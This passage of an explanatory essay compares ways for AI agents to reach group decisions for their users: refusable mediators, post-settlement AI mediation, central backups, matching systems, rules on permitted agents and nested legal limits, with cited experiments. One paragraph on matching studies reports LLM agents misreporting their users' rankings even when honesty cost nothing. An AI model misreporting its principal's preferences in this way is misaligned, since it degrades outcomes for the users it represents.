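| Mediator after a deal | A neutral AI | Every party | The deal they already have |
| Mediator with a backup | A neutral AI | Every party | A central AI decides |
| Central matching | A matching rule that uses rankings from users' agents | Anyone, by leaving an option off their list | That person may stay unmatched |
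| Rules about agents | Agents of the kinds that a platform allows or recommends | Every party | The baseline |
| Nested rules | Users' agents, within limits set by law and by providers | Every party, but nobody can refuse the law | The baseline |

### A mediator that anyone can refuse

In the house, an AI mediator could question Ana, Ben and Chloe separately and work out that X brings the largest total gain. It could then propose X with the payments from the Nash solution, which give Chloe 36.67 euros a month. The proposal takes effect only if all three accept it, and otherwise they get no pump.

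Chloe therefore can't end up below the baseline, although she can under a central AI. The mediator can also use everyone's exact figures without showing them to the other agents, an option Erdogan and colleagues describe. A series of offers would reveal some of those figures. But Chloe still has a reason to exaggerate her loss to the mediator, and because everyone can refuse, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on voluntary deals still applies. Dev is protected only if someone tells the mediator to take Dev's interests into account.

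People may also refuse a good proposal because they are angry. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and either could walk away. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. The mediators knew how much each side cared about each issue.

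The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages also became less negative after it stepped in, according to another AI that rated their emotions. One side walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Improving a deal that people already have

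A mediator can also step in after the parties have made a deal. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this in 1985 and called it *post-settlement settlement*. A neutral expert looks for a better deal, which replaces the first one only if both sides accept it, so neither side risks losing the first deal by considering another.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* reports a January 2026 experiment on this idea, in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over a web domain. The seller in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner who wanted it. Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they made. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately for three minutes each. It could read their deal and conversation but not their confidential instructions, so it depended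 on what they chose to tell it. The system then used both interviews to write a new proposal, which each person privately accepted or rejected.

Of the 75 pairs that received a proposal, 65 adopted it, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey gave these average ratings:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | No mediator | AI mediator |
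|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 |

Satisfaction with the agreement was 0.74 points higher with the mediator. Every difference except the last was statistically significant.

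The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It added details such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal contained such terms, while only 16% of those pairs' own deals had included anything besides a price.

The paper's explanation is that private information becomes less dangerous to reveal once the price is fixed. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline during the bargaining, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards she can mention it, and the AI can propose a quick transfer that the seller may want too. The experiment did not test this directly, since nobody talked to the AI before making a deal. But the paper cites an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would prefer, which was also the cheapest for the suppliers. Only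 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could have driven down the price, compared with 94% of winners asked afterwards.

This protection is incomplete because a new proposal can include a new price. If the AI mediator used the buyer's deadline to justify charging her more, she could refuse, but she would lose the quick transfer. She therefore has to trust the mediator not to change the price.

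The benefit might also shrink as people learn to expect the second stage. They would have a reason to bargain harder over the first deal, since it becomes their baseline, and to hold back concessions, such as help with the transfer, until later. The participants knew from their instructions that an AI would look for improvements, but they showed no sign of holding terms back. Their first deals included terms besides price slightly more often than the control group's. However, they negotiated only once, for a bonus of up to $3, and people who used such a mediator every month would have time to work out how to exploit it.

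Older software had much less success. In one study that the paper describes, 163 pairs had made deals that could have been better for both sides, but only 52 entered the second stage and 21 ended up with a better deal. The older programs relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and pairs had to start bargaining again to change their deal. The AI asked for people's current preferences, and they only had to answer yes or no.

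The value of the new deals is less certain because nobody scored them independently. The control group was also not interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the proposal was a "win-win".

The results provide little evidence about large groups. In the 75 pairs, 93% of individual answers were acceptances. If people in larger groups accepted at the same rate, independently of one another, all members of a ten-person group would accept 47% of the time, and all members of a thirty-person group 10% of the time. The rate would probably fall, since it is harder to write a proposal that suits thirty people than one that suits two. The group could adopt the proposal by majority vote, but then the minority would lose its protection.

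### When the group has to decide

If three flatmates' agents can't agree on a heat pump, the flatmates can do without one, but a burst pipe can't wait for the agents to agree. When a decision can't wait, a central AI could make it if mediation fails. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* reports that in controlled tests of several procedures, adding a non-binding stage before a binding one could produce the best result.

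It also recommends ensuring that bargainers know what to expect from the binding stage. Suppose Ana is certain that the AI would choose X, and Chloe is certain that it would choose Z. Ana expects 60 euros a month, Chloe expects 10, and Ben gets 10 either way. They expect 80 euros in total, but no option brings more than 50, so no proposal can satisfy them all.

If everyone knows the backup rule, its result replaces the baseline. The next table assumes that the housemates can make payments and that they share any further gain equally.

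| If mediation fails | Agreement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | X with payments | 16.67 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| The AI helps the worst-off and chooses Z | X with payments | 16.67 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| The AI lets no housemate lose and chooses Y | X with payments | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| The AI maximises the housemates' total and chooses X | X without payments | 60 | 10 | -20 |

In the last case, Ana has no reason to pay Chloe, and Chloe gains nothing from her right to refuse the mediator. A backup prevents one person from blocking a decision, but it gives whoever writes the backup rule much of the power of a central AI's operator, even if the AI never has to apply the rule.

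### Matching people through a central system

In some groups, each member can have a different outcome. If forty households on a street each want an installer, the problem is deciding which installer each household gets. Their agents could contact installers one by one, or send rankings to a central system that uses a matching rule such as deferred acceptance.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared the two approaches in small markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. They called a result *stable* if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the software put agents together at random to negotiate, results were stable in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Agents that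 could choose whom to approach also usually did worse than deferred acceptance, but in three settings their results were stable at least 99% of the time.

However, agents may lie even when a rule gives them no reason to. One of the other rules, *top trading cycles*, gives no such reason and always produces an efficient match if agents are honest. But in some of the simulated job markets, it produced an efficient match less than half the time, apparently because agents misreported their rankings anyway.

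The agents in these tests knew their users' rankings exactly. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes simulations in which the system first has to find out what people want. Customers looking for contractors each weighted six qualities differently, and a standard form captured only a few rough priorities. Matches improved when a language model read a description in the customer's own words, but follow-up questions added little.

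Central matching worked better than having people search for themselves when the system could learn their preferences well and each message took up enough of their attention. When preferences were hard to convey, customers did better by contacting contractors themselves and refining their requests as they went.

The simulation then gave every customer an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, which implies that they answered only about a fifth as many requests as before. Net welfare dropped by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, because agents could show how much they wanted a contractor without everybody messaging everybody else.

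The size of the collapse depends on how many requests a contractor can handle, and real contractors with good agents of their own might handle more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether congestion could cancel out the benefit of easier searching. Prices are one remedy, but *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites research showing that a platform can also restore the lost welfare by limiting or redirecting applications. That would suit school places, which few people would want to sell to the highest bidder.

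Central matching avoids the flood of messages and much of the haggling, but like other uses of a central AI, it has difficulty with preferences that people can't express. Strange Loop Canon describes a theoretical model by the economist Annie Liang in which, if personality is complex enough, meeting two people in person works better than searching through infinitely many imperfect AI copies. Matching also can't decide where to put the heat pump, because Ana, Ben and Chloe must all accept the same location.

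### Choosing which agents may bargain

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that a mediator step in earlier, when people choose their agents. In their main example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive AI model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. The payoffs include the cost of the agents:

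| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left to themselves, the parties reach the outcome in the first row. Both would do better in the second row, but each could then gain by switching to a cheap model. If a platform bans the tool, they reach the outcome in the third row. The total rises, but the second party loses slightly, so the ban benefits both only if someone compensates that party.

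A platform can coordinate agents by recommending an option without banning the others. Suppose Ana's agent negotiates best in ordinary language and Chloe's in a structured format. If both agents use the same format, the person who prefers it gains 5 and the other gains 3. If the formats differ, each person loses 2. The platform could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both. If both followed the recommendation, each would gain 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring it if the other followed it.

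Madmon and Tennenholtz also used bargaining results from 13 older models to calculate which ones two self-interested people would choose. Restricting them to a list of Gemini models raised the total gain by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for people who followed the advice, raised it by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a third as much as the improvement. But adding one more Gemini model to the list could have led both people to choose it, leaving the total gain lower than with no restriction. These are predictions, and no real users made the choices.

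Such rules could stop Ana from gaining an advantage just by buying a better agent. They do nothing about holdouts or Dev. They also give power to the platform, which may prefer a list of its own models.

### Bargaining inside fixed limits

Krier compares the limits on a user's agent to Russian dolls, with the law outermost, then the provider's terms, then the user's instructions. Lawmakers don't need to know what Ana wants, and the agents can't bargain away a protection the law gives Dev.

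In the house, the outcome depends on where the noise limit applies. If the law restricts noise at a neighbour's wall, it rules out Y, and the agents can choose X with payments. If it restricts noise at every bedroom window, it rules out X too, and the house gets Z, which brings 30 euros instead of 50. A better law might let people waive the limit at their own window. Chloe could then accept X in return for payment, while Dev would keep a quiet wall unless the household offered enough for a waiver. But people who badly need money might sell protection they will regret losing, so the law should not let them waive limits on serious dangers.

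Krier relies on competition to keep providers loyal to users, who can leave a bad agent. But users first have to notice that an agent is bad, and people in Project Deal hardly seemed to. Independent testing would make this competition more effective. Providers could also leave part of the decision to the user. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an agent act by itself but giving its user a limited time to veto the result.

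No higher authority enforces the limits on the state, which is the outermost layer of rules. Krier acknowledges this and hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would help deter abuses of power. Nested rules therefore keep some of the danger of a central AI, but a government that sets noise limits has much less control over Chloe's life than one that chooses where every pump goes.

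### Which design suits which group

A mediator whose proposals anyone can refuse suits a small group that can live without an agreement. Payments help, but the mediator can also look for trades, such as one person taking the garage and another the spot by the window. If the group already has a deal, a second stage takes each person only a few minutes. If the group can't tolerate having no decision, it needs a backup way to decide, preferably one that limits how much anyone can lose.

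Central matching is better for large numbers of people who each need a partner or a place, as long as those left unmatched can try elsewhere. It can work without payments. Rules about agents make the most sense on a platform where many strangers bargain and some have much better agents than others. Under these rules, users don't need to pay one another, though the platform may have to pay for vouchers.

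When a decision could seriously harm people outside the group, the group should have to stay within legal limits, whichever design it uses. For a small harm, such as a pump's hum disturbing a neighbour, a charge or a limit that the neighbour can waive is probably enough.

The hardest case is a large group that needs one shared decision, such as the street that wants a noise barrier. Hundreds of people who can each refuse will rarely all agree, even with a mediator. If having no barrier is tolerable, the street can keep everyone's veto and accept that it will probably never build one. Otherwise, a vote or a central AI must have the power to bind those who object, and the residents' agents can only argue over the proposal and compensation for the people it leaves worse off.
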